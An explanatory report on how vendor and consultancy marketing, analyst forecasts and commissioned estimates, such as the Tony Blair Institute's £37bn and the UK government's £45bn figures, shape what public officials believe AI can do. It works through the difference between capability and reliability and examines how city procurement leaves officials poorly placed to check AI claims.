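# How consultancy and vendor marketing shapes what public officials believe AI can do

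## What do governments buy when they buy AI, and who advises them?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise medical records, watch computer networks for intruders, answer telephone calls and draft letters. Private firms build many of these systems. Private firms also supply much of what officials know about AI, and many of those firms earn more when a government adopts it. "Officials" here means the civil servants, local government employees and ministers who advise on, buy or use technology for a public body.

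The US federal government publishes an inventory of its AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 of them across 41 agencies in 2025, up from 710 in 2023. Most entries don't say who built the system. Among the roughly 1,600 that do, unfinished projects were split about evenly between contractors and in-house staff, but contractors had worked on 72% of the systems already in use. Brookings suggested two possible explanations for the gap. Agencies may be getting better at building their own systems, or they may be able to build a prototype but need a vendor (a company that sells AI products or services to public bodies) to make it work at full scale.

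The inventory is a rough guide to what counts as AI. Some agencies listed R and Stata, two ordinary statistics tools, while others did not. In an earlier round, the US audit office, GAO, found that two agencies had listed items they later decided were not AI.

### Four products, one label

Fixed-rule automation is the oldest technology that vendors sell as AI. A person writes the rules, such as "if the declared income is above this limit, send the claim to an officer", and the software applies them. The same claim always gets the same answer, and anyone can read the rule to see why.

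Statistical prediction systems find patterns in past records instead of following handwritten rules, and use those patterns to give a new case a score or a label, such as "probable fraud". GovExec (2026) reported that the US Department of Veterans Affairs lists one that looks for anomalous behaviour. A buyer can test such a system on old cases with known outcomes, though the test means little if next year's cases look different.

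Chat and writing assistants produce text using a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing how to continue a passage. Veterans Affairs also has some of these, including one that summarises clinical data and a "VoiceBot" for its call centre. Readers can find errors hard to spot because the incorrect sentences are as fluent as the correct ones.

An agent uses the same sort of model as an assistant but can also act. It can look up a record, change a booking or issue a refund, and it chooses its own next step, often without anyone approving each action. A person can catch an assistant's mistake before sending the draft, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone reviews it.

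Vendors have a reason to blur these categories, because buyers ask for the newest one. Gartner, a firm that sells research on the technology market, uses the term "agent washing" for relabeling a chatbot or an assistant as an agent. In June 2025 Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2025). Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the number of genuine ones is probably much higher now, but vendors can still relabel a product at almost no cost.

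### Capability, reliability and benefit

Capability is what an AI system can do at least sometimes, under favourable conditions. Reliability is how often it does that correctly on the cases a given office handles. Benefit is what the public body gains after subtracting the costs of checking, errors and change. A claim can be true of a system's capability but false of its reliability and benefit.

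Suppose a city's benefits office sends out 1,000 decision letters a week, and each takes an officer 12 minutes to write, for a total of 200 hours. A vendor demonstrates a tool that drafts the letters in seconds, using twenty tidy cases, and all twenty letters come out right. The vendor says the tool "drafts accurate benefit letters", which is true of the cases in the demonstration.

The office's real cases include backdated rent increases, people who moved in the middle of the month and couples who separated halfway through a claim. The tool does worse on these, and over a whole week it gets 900 of 1,000 letters right. The other 100 contain a wrong sum or a wrong appeal deadline. Nobody knows which 100, so an officer has to check every letter against the file, which takes 10 minutes a letter, or 167 hours. The officers catch 90 of the bad letters and rewrite them, which takes 18 hours. They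 miss the other ten, and each of those takes three hours of phone calls and corrections, or 30 hours in all. The total is 215 hours a week, 15 more than before the office had the tool, and the office also pays for a licence.

In the second version of the example, the only change is that the tool marks 200 letters as doubtful, including all 100 that it gets wrong. Officers read only those 200, which takes 33 hours. Rewriting still takes 18 hours and putting things right still takes 30, so the week's work comes to 81 hours, a saving of about 119, although the tool is 90% accurate in both versions.

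Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this sort of difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. One of their measures, outcome consistency, comes from running each task several times. Each task scores $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the system succeeds, and outcome consistency is the average score over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A letter tool with a nine-in-ten chance of getting each letter right scores 0.64. A tool that always gets nine of ten equally common kinds of letter right and always gets the tenth wrong has the same average accuracy but scores 1, and the office can give the tenth kind to a person.

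The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, then again with reworded instructions and with deliberate faults in the tools. Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Newer models broke the rules of the task less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better. But on the general tasks they did not get noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which is the ability that turns the letter office's loss into a saving. The team used only two benchmarks with one software set-up each, and vendors have since released newer models, so the size of the gap between accuracy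 and reliability may have changed. The distinction between the two still matters, because, as Rabanser and colleagues argue, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when nobody is supervising it.

### Who gives the advice, and how they earn their money

Vendors regularly advise officials through demonstrations, briefings and training. They charge by the user or by the amount of use, and some start with very low prices. For example, the US procurement agency GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT at $1 per agency. A vendor usually knows better than anyone where its product fails, but it earns nothing if an official concludes that fixed rules would be enough.

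Large consultancies often earn money from installing technology as well as from advising on it. *A Hybrid Management Consulting Business Model* (van Beek, 2026), written by someone who entered the trade in 1983, describes firms that charge hourly or daily rates, with partners cultivating the client and junior staff doing much of the intensive work. The article is blunt about the conflict of interest that arises when consultants advise a client on digital transformation and then sell the implementation. It adds that clients rarely hold consultants to account for how the advice turned out.

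*Big Four scoop £1.5bn in government contracts* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC had won over £1.5 billion of UK public contracts in 2026 by mid-October, compared with £1.04 billion in the whole of 2025. Deloitte won £650 million of this, mostly for IT, digital and data work. Not all of the contracts are about AI, and the largest, worth £456 million, is for KPMG and EY to train civil servants.

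Analyst firms sell research and forecasts to companies that buy or make technology. In August 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%, and warned software executives that they had three to six months to settle a strategy. Two months earlier it had predicted that more than 40% of agent projects would be canceled by the end of 2027. Both predictions can be true, and either could lead a worried executive to subscribe. Vendors use the reports too. OneReach.ai, which sells an agent platform, offers visitors to its website a *Complimentary Gartner® Report*.

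Policy institutes publish research on public questions and are funded mostly by grants, donations and membership fees. They have no AI systems to sell, but they do have funders and often a standpoint. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, for example, argues that decades of downsizing have caught governments in a "consulting trap", and counts Deloitte among the biggest boosters of AI in government.

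### What a consultancy gains when its client adopts AI

Over the past year or so, the large consultancies have formed partnerships with AI companies. In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced alliances with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini (Fortune, 2026). KPMG followed in July (Gaetano, 2026, *KPMG working with OpenAI on new enterprise tech model*), and IBM advertises a dedicated OpenAI practice (*OpenAI consulting services*, 2026). In August Bain & Company (2026) announced a partnership with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

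Anthropic's *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network* describes an October 2025 agreement under which Deloitte gives its whole workforce access to Claude, certifies 15,000 of its professionals on it, and sets up a centre whose specialists help to move pilots into full production. The two firms also build products for regulated fields, including public services. Deloitte is therefore a customer of Anthropic, with its largest business deployment up to then, and also helps to install its product. It may well be advising the organisation that is deciding whether to buy.

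In May 2026 Accenture Federal Services, the Accenture subsidiary that works for the US government, became an "Implementation Partner" for OpenAI in the federal market. It has a group of OpenAI-trained engineers and a simulated government agency where officials can try out AI agents, and it promises to take clients from experiment to deployment "in weeks, not years". Its chief executive, Ron Ash, said that agencies "can no longer afford slow, siloed adoption". He may be right, but his company sells services meant to speed up adoption. The announcement includes headcounts and promises of speed but no error rates or measured savings.

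These programmes give consultancies an incentive to sell the vendor's products. In June, OpenAI (2026) put $150 million into a partner network, aiming to certify 300,000 consultants by the end of the year. Partners climb through three tiers, Select, Advanced and Elite, and the criteria include sales performance and joint selling with OpenAI, alongside technical capability and deployment experience. OpenAI's directory entry, *Accenture Federal Services*, lists the firm as an Elite partner for government. An official could easily read that as a grade for competence, although it is partly based on sales.

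None of this requires anyone to be dishonest, and the pull towards one particular vendor is weaker than it looks. Accenture also has a business group for Claude, and about 30,000 of its staff are to be trained on it, according to Anthropic (2025). *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Bain belongs to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes. A firm that works with both vendors can be fairly relaxed about which model the client picks, but it would rather not hear that the client needs neither. It has more reason to feel this way now, because general consulting shrank in the UK in the Big Four's last financial year, while AI and technology advice grew along with compulsory regulatory work, according to *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic’s new AI venture* (Ward-Brennan, 2026).

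Even the distinction between vendors and consultancies is becoming less clear. Anthropic plans to start a European consultancy with the private equity firm Hg. Accenture, which sells Claude-based services, will also help with independent evaluation of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page dates this arrangement to September 2026.

### Consultocracy and The Big Con

Concern about consultants' influence on government is much older than language models. The public administration scholars Christopher Hood and Michael Jackson coined the word "consultocracy" in 1991, and later writers used it for a state in which unelected consultants take over debates that belong to accountable politicians. *Consultocracy and its discontents* (Ylönen and Kuusela, 2018) broadens the term to any case where short-term outside expertise replaces the long-term work of civil servants. The broader definition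 includes IT contracts, where a choice that looks technical can determine policy for years.

Their evidence comes from Finland, where they collected records of ministries' payments for expert services from 1998 to 2011, read contracts, and interviewed 52 civil servants, politicians, consultants and others. Between 2006 and 2010 the government's payroll costs fell by €216 million while its purchases of outside services rose by more than €500 million. The records also showed repeated purchases from the same supplier at slightly over €29,000 each, just under the €30,000 threshold for a competitive tender.

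Ylönen and Kuusela identified four effects from this material. Knowledge that the public paid for becomes the supplier's property, and the client comes to depend on the supplier. Offices lose tacit knowledge, which people carry in their heads and never write down. Accountability weakens, and short-term, business-style goals crowd out other ways of thinking about a problem. Ylönen and Kuusela looked for problems in cases picked for their relevance, so their study explains how these harms come about, but not how common they are or whether the benefits outweigh them.

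Mazzucato and Collington argue more broadly in *The Big Con* (2023) that consultancies play a confidence trick on "hollowed-out and risk-averse governments". Their core argument is about learning, and Radanović (2024), in a review, identifies the book's central question as what happens to the brain of an organisation when somebody else does the work. An office that runs its own systems learns what tends to go wrong by repairing them. Once it hands the work over, it stops learning this, so when a supplier next makes a bid, the office has fewer people who can judge it and more need of a consultant.

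Some of Mazzucato and Collington's evidence is weaker than their argument. Their Social Europe article, *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism*, cites France, where consultancies were deeply involved in the Covid-19 vaccination drive and only 5,000 people had had a dose by early January 2021, against 316,000 in Germany. But France might have been slow without the consultancies. The argument about learning holds up better, and it fits the letter-drafting tool fairly well. To find out that the tool gets 100 letters in 1,000 wrong, the office needs someone who can run it on past cases and count the errors. Brookings found that fewer than 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs the US government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills.

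Consultancies reply that they carry experience from one client to the next. Van Beek counts this among their real strengths, because consultants rotate across industries and firms spend heavily on sharing what they learn internally. This is a good argument. A county might buy a letter-drafting system once in ten years, while a consultancy that has installed one in fifteen counties already knows that it makes mistakes in cases involving separated couples. Mazzucato and Collington themselves accept that outsiders with genuine knowledge can be valuable if they advise from the sidelines.

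But a consultancy's experience in one field may not apply in another. Mazzucato and Collington cite a French researcher's complaint that consultancies brought models from other industries that did not always suit public health. Some officials hire a consultancy mainly to lend weight to a decision they have already made, so its experience hardly matters. The consultancy also keeps the records of the fifteen counties' mistakes, and the sixteenth county sees them only if it asks during procurement, the formal process by which a public body chooses, contracts and pays a supplier.

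## How are commercial claims about AI produced?

The sixteenth county will hear about the letter-drafting tool long before it can ask anyone for error records. The vendor's slides may promise "95% accuracy" or "letters in a fifth of the time". A consultancy may send a free "thought leadership" report, which firms publish to build their reputation and attract clients. The report will probably contain a survey, a forecast or a story about another council. Such material can mislead an official without being false. Usually it is based on a real number, but the writer has left out the information needed to interpret it.

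### Accuracy and time savings

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a system gets right, so it depends on which cases the tester chose. Suppose a vendor sells a fraud detector that correctly judges 95% of honest claims and 95% of fraudulent ones. The vendor tests it on 1,000 claims, half of them fraudulent. The detector flags 500 claims, of which 475 are fraudulent, so 95% of its flags are correct.

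A vendor can truthfully advertise a fraud detector as 95% accurate even if most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. If a benefits office runs the detector on 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, it might catch 95 of the fraudulent claims but also flag 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. About 84% of the flagged claims would then be honest. A program that approved every claim would be 99% accurate in this office and catch no fraud.

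Official documents also contain loose claims about accuracy. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), a guide for officials who write business cases, illustrates better decisions with the claim that AI systems are more accurate than radiologists at cancer screening. A reader can't tell from the sentence which system or radiologists were compared, or how many of the patients had cancer.

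A claim that a tool saves time depends on how long the task takes with and without it. A vendor that promises letters in a fifth of the time may have compared its tool with an officer typing on a blank page. If the office already uses templates, much of that saving disappears. The vendor may also have left out the time spent checking the draft. Some figures come from asking users to guess how much time they saved. In a letter on UK Parliament's website, MPs suspected that the government's "curiously specific" figure of 26 minutes a day was produced this way.

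Even a carefully measured time saving applies only to the task the researchers timed. The framework cites a study in which people wrote business documents in 17 minutes with ChatGPT and 27 minutes without it, a saving of 37%. A caseworker who spends three hours of a 37-hour week on such documents would save about 67 minutes, or 3% of the week. The framework also cites a study of customer-support staff who handled 14% more inquiries an hour with an AI tool. The least skilled staff gained 34% and the most skilled gained almost nothing, so an office of experienced people would probably gain much less than 14%.

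### Surveys, forecasts and success stories

If a survey finds that most public-sector leaders expect AI to raise productivity, it is evidence of their expectations, not of AI's effect on productivity. Leaders who have already approved a purchase are judging their own decision, and few leaders do the routine work, such as writing letters, that AI is meant to speed up. An official would also want to know who received the questionnaire, how many people didn't respond and how the questions were worded.

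Surveys of the public have similar problems. *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), a BCG report on how governments approve AI systems, draws on the consultancy's own survey of citizens in more than 40 countries. BCG found that self-reported AI proficiency beyond a basic level "rose by roughly 9%" between 2024 and 2026. If a third of respondents were proficient in 2024, the share in 2026 could be 36% or 42%, depending on whether BCG meant per cent or percentage points. BCG also warns that governments that fall too far behind may lose the public's confidence. That may well be true, but the figures it gives there are about people's own use of AI.

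Forecasters multiply several assumptions about the future and often publish only the result. BCG estimates that generative AI could bring governments worldwide $1.75 trillion a year in productivity benefits by 2033. To check this, an official would need to know how many workers BCG counted, how much of their work it expects AI to do, how fast it expects governments to adopt AI, and how much it thinks an hour of work is worth. Even then, the official would have to wait seven years to compare the forecast with what happened. The word "could" also makes the forecast very hard to refute, because if the benefits never appear, BCG can reply that governments adopted AI too slowly or badly.

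Success stories are more concrete, and some of those in the *Digital and Data Benefits framework* are impressive. Citizens Advice Scotland, a charity, used an AI system to cut the annual cost of a service from £500,000 to under £30,000, and waiting times fell from 24 hours to under a minute. But the charity moved its advisers from the contact centre to frontline work, so it presumably still pays them out of a different budget. Telford and Wrekin Council saw a 35% drop in calls after it introduced a chatbot. Some of those callers got their answer from the chatbot, but others may have given up, and the council would have to contact them to find out how many did. Derby City Council's telephone system "handles" 45% of incoming calls, but it can also direct callers to more than 40 departments, so "handling" may include putting someone through to a person.

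A story like this shows capability, meaning that a result is possible. It gives little indication of how often other councils get the same result, because brochures rarely mention councils that tried a chatbot and switched it off.

### Reports that cite each other

An official who doubts a number can look at the reference. *Easy to read, easier to write* (Mackenzie, Radeljić and Heslinga, 2025) is a bibliometric review that systematically examines the references in recent consultancy reports on the use of AI in business, policymaking and strategic management.

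They found that people use these reports a great deal because the reports concentrate on solutions for clients, firms produce them quickly, and they are easy to get. These advantages help the reports compete with academic research. An official with a business case due on Friday can download a consultancy report in a minute, while a university study of the same question may be two years away or behind a paywall.

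The evidence in the consultancy reports was often unsatisfactory. Some relied on other consultancy reports, a practice that Mackenzie and colleagues call "references-clubbing". Others cited surveys without explaining their methods, and some had poor references or none. The review is evidence of how well consultancies support their claims, but not of how many claims are wrong, since a badly sourced claim can still be true. Mackenzie and colleagues recommend ways to assess the quality of such reports and more collaboration between consultants and management scientists, but they don't advise officials to stop reading the reports.

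Their complaint also applies to documents that quote consultancies. The UK framework cites KPMG research suggesting that lower user satisfaction could increase public-sector cost bases "by up to 10x". Taken literally, a £1 billion service could cost £10 billion if user satisfaction fell far enough. KPMG may have meant something narrower, such as the cost of a single transaction, but an official who copies the sentence into a business case won't know that.

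*Trust Imperative 5.0* shows how a careful-looking report is put together. BCG and Salesforce, a US software company that sells AI agents, jointly funded and developed it with help from a non-profit, the Centre for Public Impact. Three of the five authors work for BCG and two for Salesforce. The first-named BCG author also chairs the Centre for Public Impact in Australia and New Zealand, so the Centre is less independent of BCG than it sounds. BCG discloses all of this on the pages after the conclusion.

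The research consisted of reading public documents and holding about 20 interviews in ten countries with officials, regulators, vendors and other experts. BCG fairly calls the interviews "illustrative and qualitative", and they produced good examples. In one agency, officials found 71 points where different teams had asked for the same or nearly the same information. New South Wales replaced a risk assessment that could take 40 hours with a first check that takes under 30 minutes.

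But the $1.75 trillion figure, which supports the report's argument that delay is expensive, is BCG's own estimate and can't have come from the interviews. Some of the findings are also complaints one would expect from a vendor. One agency asked a platform provider how someone else had trained the model its platform used, and one customer wanted a guarantee that the product wouldn't change during the contract. BCG and Salesforce treat these requests as misdirected and suggest that agencies use suppliers' standard evidence packs more. That would save time, and the report says agencies must still test performance in their own setting. It also accepts that some uses of AI agents may be inappropriate where decisions affect people's rights. Still, its proposed measures of success include the number of active AI users and the number of low-risk and medium-risk uses approved, both of which rise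 when Salesforce sells more.

Other firms have produced estimates of how much government work AI could do. *AI and the Public Sector*, which the research firm Public First wrote for Google Cloud in 2024, estimated that AI could do up to a third of daily tasks in the UK public sector, worth up to £38 billion by 2030. Deloitte's *Generative AI for government work tasks* rated more than 19,000 tasks from US Department of Labor data, partly to reduce the uncertainty that "stalls adoption". By contrast, Roland Berger's *The public sector in the age of Gen AI* concluded that generative AI would have little or no effect on 64% of public employment.

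### How the Tony Blair Institute reached £37 billion a year

Estimates of how much AI could save a country's public sector usually multiply the hours that public employees work by their pay and by the share of those hours that AI could save. The best-known British example is *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute founded by the former prime minister. It uses the public sector's annual wage bill, £240 billion, for hours multiplied by pay. The share of hours that AI could save is harder to estimate.

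To estimate it, the institute started with about 20,000 tasks from O*NET, a US database that describes what people do in each occupation. According to the researcher Card in *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, the institute asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to classify each task by several features that affect whether AI can do it. It then gave GPT-4 the task and those classifications and asked what type of AI tool could do the task, how much time the tool would save and whether it would be worth the cost. The institute had considered using human experts but decided that so many judgements would make the analysis "intractable".

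*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had already combined human ratings with GPT-4's to estimate that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of around 80% of US workers. The Tony Blair Institute criticised that approach, partly because models like GPT-4 are "mysterious", but, as Card points out, it then used a very similar method without human ratings.

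According to GPT-4's answers, AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. The institute sensibly lowered the saving to about a sixth of all hours. It assumed that 2.3 million people in overstretched jobs, such as nurses and science teachers, would use the saved time to work less unpaid overtime, and that nobody would cut their posts. The reduced saving was worth £41 billion a year, or £37 billion after £4 billion in annual running costs.

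The whole calculation fits on one line:

$$N = W \times s \times c - R$$

Here $N$ is the net saving, $W$ the wage bill, $s$ the share of working time that AI saves, $c$ the share of that time that the government turns into money, and $R$ the running cost. The institute's figures are $W$ = £240 billion, $s$ = 17.1% (which it rounds to a "sixth") and $R$ = £4 billion. Its headline figure also requires $c$ = 1, meaning that the government cuts a post for every post's worth of time saved. The table changes one assumption at a time.

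| Assumption changed | Saving before running costs | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | £41bn | £37bn |
| Running costs are twice as high | £41bn | £33bn |
| Checking the AI's work uses up a third of the saved time | £27bn | £23bn |
| AI saves half as much time | £20.5bn | £16.5bn |
| The government turns 17% of the saved time into money | £7bn | £3bn |

The 17% in the last row is the share of potential savings that the government classed as cost reductions when it estimated the effect of AI on the civil service in 2026. Applying this figure to the rest of the public sector is a rough guess, but no rougher than assuming that $c$ = 1.

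The Tony Blair Institute acknowledged that the government would save the money only if it chose to shrink the workforce by about a million people, and that ministers could instead spend the gains on more frontline staff. It said little about where the cuts would fall. The public sector has nearly six million employees, 2.3 million of them protected, so a million job losses would remove more than one in four of the rest.

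*Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025), by the UK campaign group Connected by Data, gives reasons to expect a low value of $c$. An office with a backlog will use the saved time to work through it, and a policy team that researches faster will get more research to do. Cash savings come mainly from jobs where demand is steady, such as answering routine calls or entering data from paper forms, and the government has already cut many of these. Between 2010 and 2024, the benefits department lost 63% of its junior administrative staff and the tax authority lost 59%.

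In its defence, the Tony Blair Institute pointed to other studies that treat ChatGPT's answers as a kind of "wisdom of the crowd", because the model has learned from so much of what people have written. It also compared two of its own results with an experiment on similar work. GPT-4's ratings implied time savings of 24.7% for management analysts and 19.5% for project managers, "very close" to what the experimenters had measured. This is a real check, but it covers only two desk jobs and provides little evidence about prison officers or caretakers. The institute also reported that its net benefits were "only somewhat sensitive" to the cost and speed of the rollout. The table supports this for cost, but the total depends much more on $s$ and $c$.

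After some mocking press coverage, the institute told PC Gamer that "we did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results" and that its method built on academic papers and empirical research (*AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial*). Critics also objected to the task list, and a columnist in the Taipei Times (2024) pointed out that O*NET describes American jobs.

Card made a deeper objection, which would apply even if human experts had done the rating. One O*NET task is to compile and analyse data on conditions such as drainage for environmental reports. People who do this already use software, some of which might count as AI, and better tools would change the task itself. So it's unclear what either an expert or a model is estimating when asked how much of the task AI can do. Card also found that the report gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the work.

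Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that a current one would probably assess what AI can do more accurately. AI can also now do far more of the tasks on the list, so the institute's 40% may be too low. But a model can't determine from a database entry how long a task takes in a particular office, or whether the manager would cut the post.

The institute's funding is also relevant. According to *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study*, one critic said its largest donor was Larry Ellison of Oracle, a big provider of data centres. Ellison has reportedly given more than $100 million.

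This was the institute's second estimate in two months. The Tony Blair Institute's *AI Could Save Government £200 Billion Over Five Years* (May 2024), produced with the British AI company Faculty, estimated savings equal to £40 billion a year. Connected by Data traced that figure to a wage bill of £176 billion and a government digital unit's finding that AI could automate about a third of tasks. A third of £176 billion is £58 billion, which development costs reduce to £40 billion. The July estimate reached nearly the same total from a wage bill £64 billion larger and a share of time half as big, so the similarity of the two totals is weak confirmation of either.

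The institute later reused its task database for local government. UKAuthority's *Tony Blair Institute bangs drum for AI in local government* reports that the institute mapped the work of one council and found that AI could automate or improve at least 26% of tasks, equivalent to a million hours or £30 million a year. The headline figure for all councils in England and Wales was up to £8 billion.

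### Where the government's £45 billion came from

In January 2025 the UK government published its *State of digital government review*, which estimated unrealised savings and productivity benefits at over £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public spending. The technology secretary called this a "jackpot". According to The Stack's *HMG sees 45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*, the consultancy Bain delivered the review, using the views of more than 500 leaders from 120 organisations. Bain now has partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the review also criticises the state's heavy spending on consultants, and the £45 billion estimate came largely from the government's own analysts.

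The £45 billion figure covers all digital technology, although people often quote it as if it were about AI. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* describes a ministerial note that attributes £36 billion to simplifying and automating work, £4 billion to moving services online, and £6 billion to reducing fraud and error. Another minister had given the fraud figure as £10 billion, according to Civil Service World's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*. The parts add up to £46 billion with the lower fraud figure and £50 billion with the higher one.

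The £36 billion figure began as an internal analysis of central government, the National Health Service (NHS) and the police. It came from the digital unit whose "third of tasks" figure lay behind the Tony Blair Institute's May estimate. Officials then scaled it up to the whole public sector. The government called £36 billion the conservative end of a range that went up to £72 billion, so its uncertainty about this one component was almost as large as the entire headline figure. It gave no date for achieving the savings and had not yet worked out what the projects would cost. Connected by Data found a much smaller figure, £4.8 billion, in an answer to Parliament, but that covered only the civil service.

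Estimates based on assumptions about individual services can be far smaller. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, counted about 143 million complex but repetitive government transactions a year and judged 84% of them highly automatable. Saving one minute on each would free 1,200 person-years of work. Connected by Data valued that time at a junior administrator's salary and got £29 million. Saving half an hour on each would be worth less than £900 million.

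Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method behind the £45 billion figure was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She expected some large, easy gains at first, then many projects that would each save perhaps 1% and use up people who could be doing something else. Ministers defended the figure as a detailed, bottom-up analysis. They expected to turn "a sizable proportion" of it into cash after substantial investment, and promised to work with academics on a better method.

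A partial revision appeared in April 2026 in the *Digital and Data Benefits framework*. The Government Digital Service had used a language model to read 200,000 civil service job descriptions and score more than 1.5 million tasks for their potential for automation or assistance by AI. This is better than using a list of American occupations because it covers the jobs in question, but a job description is the employer's account of a post and may not match how its holder spends the day. The new estimate for the civil service was £6.3 billion a year, up from £4.8 billion. Only £1.1 billion of that, the 17% in the table, was potential cost reductions. The other £5.2 billion was the value of extra work that staff could do in the time saved.

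The framework equates that £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would make a civil servant's time worth £1,000 an hour. Elsewhere it values 20 million working days at £3.1 billion, or £155 a day. At that rate, £5.2 billion would represent about 250 million hours, so perhaps 5.2 million is the number of hours saved each week. The slip may not affect the total, but the framework is meant to teach officials how to value the benefits of technology in money, and nobody seems to have checked these two figures against each other.

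For the wider public sector, the framework repeats an earlier estimate of £23.7 billion, which covers health, education and the police. Adding the civil service brings the total to £30 billion, compared with the 2025 figure of £36 billion. The £30 billion leaves out local government, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

The Treasury treated the £45 billion with some caution. When a member of Parliament asked why the 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, had not included the savings, the reply described the figure as a long-term estimate of potential benefits (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Yet the same Spending Review promised "a step change in investment in digital and AI", and Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* reports that estimates of up to £45 billion informed that commitment.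 The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, thinks such estimates need much closer scrutiny before they shape budgets and workforce plans. In June 2026, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the government still had no detailed, measurable plan for its digital programme.

Microsoft has also called for a new AI delivery unit in Whitehall, in a policy paper that builds on the Tony Blair Institute's idea of an "AI Mission Control" in the prime minister's office. The Treasury has since announced an external group to advise on spreading AI through the public sector. Its members include IBM, Faculty and the Tony Blair Institute, according to Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025*.

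## How do the claims reach officials, and can officials check them?

Most officials come across commercial claims when their own office has something to buy. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes this process, drawing on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The interviewees included technology chiefs, privacy specialists and procurement staff. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves and relied on outside suppliers.

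Cities buy AI under the same rules they use to buy pencils and school buses. In a full purchase, the city does market research, then issues a request for proposals, a document that describes what it needs and invites vendors to bid. It then scores the bids, sees a demonstration and signs a contract.

### From the first sales call to the signature

Suppose a county wants help with its benefit letters. Before any formal step, an official reads free reports, takes calls and watches a vendor's presentation. Almost all of this material comes from vendors and consultancies. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives' demonstrations had a lot of influence over what cities thought AI could do and what might go wrong. Vendors often left out basic information unless asked. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give wrong answers, because inaccuracy was "not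 part of the conversation" with the vendor. Some cities paid consultants, including Gartner's, to research the market.

An official's own office writes the request for proposals, so the request is the office's best chance to decide what vendors must prove. But officials can only ask for things that have occurred to them. An official who first learned about AI from a vendor's presentation may well request "a generative AI drafting tool" when the county needs fewer wrong letters, which better templates might achieve. Employees of cities that had no AI standards often told Johnson and colleagues that they weren't sure what to ask.

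The usual checklist for buying software doesn't help officials much in checking claims about AI. City IT reviewers look at security, ease of use, set-up and whether the product works with existing systems. They don't normally ask how often it gives the right answer, because they assume that someone has programmed it correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a payroll program but not for a language model.

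Officials score bids that the vendors write themselves. In one city, about ten employees read each bid and gave it between 1 and 15 points on each of several criteria, such as the qualifications of the project team and the project plan. They then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. With this kind of scoring, high marks on other criteria can easily outweigh weak evidence of accuracy. For example, suppose evidence of accuracy is one of five criteria. A vendor with good test results gets 14 points for evidence and 10 for each of the other criteria, a total of 54. A vendor with no results but a polished plan gets 5 for evidence and 13 for each of the others, and wins with 57.

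At the demonstration the official finally sees the product working, usually on cases that the vendor has prepared. Even if the county picked the cases at random, a short demonstration would prove little. A tool that gets nine letters in ten right has a 12% chance of getting twenty out of twenty right. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below $e$, the county needs $n$ correct letters in a row, where

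$$(1-e)^n \le 0.05$$

To show with 95% confidence that the tool's error rate is below 5%, an officer would need to check 59 randomly chosen letters and find no errors. For a rate below 1%, the number is about 300. If each letter takes ten minutes to check, 300 letters take 50 hours. That is a small amount of work for a contract that lasts several years, but the county needs access to the tool to do it.

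The county often can't use the tool before buying it. Cities in the study had to negotiate and sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, so the county would learn how often the tool is wrong only after agreeing to pay. A paid pilot can let it find out before committing to a full contract. Lawyers on both sides usually start from standard templates. The city's covers matters such as data security and data ownership, and the vendor's covers terms of use and support. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. Three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated once problems appeared, and cities often did not reopen their contracts.

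### What happens when officials ask

Some officials asked vendors whether their training data included copyrighted work, whether they would train their models on the city's data, and how accuracy differed between groups of residents. Many vendors refused to answer, often citing intellectual property.

Even when vendors answer officials' questions, officials may not be able to interpret the answers. A privacy specialist whom Johnson and colleagues call Jennifer said her department asked vendors for figures such as R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for, but then didn't know whether the figure was good. That depends on the task, since an R-squared of 0.6 might be excellent for predicting calls to a crisis line but far too low for calculating pensions. Public-sector tasks also lack standard test sets, so each vendor reports results on its own data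 and the city can't compare them.

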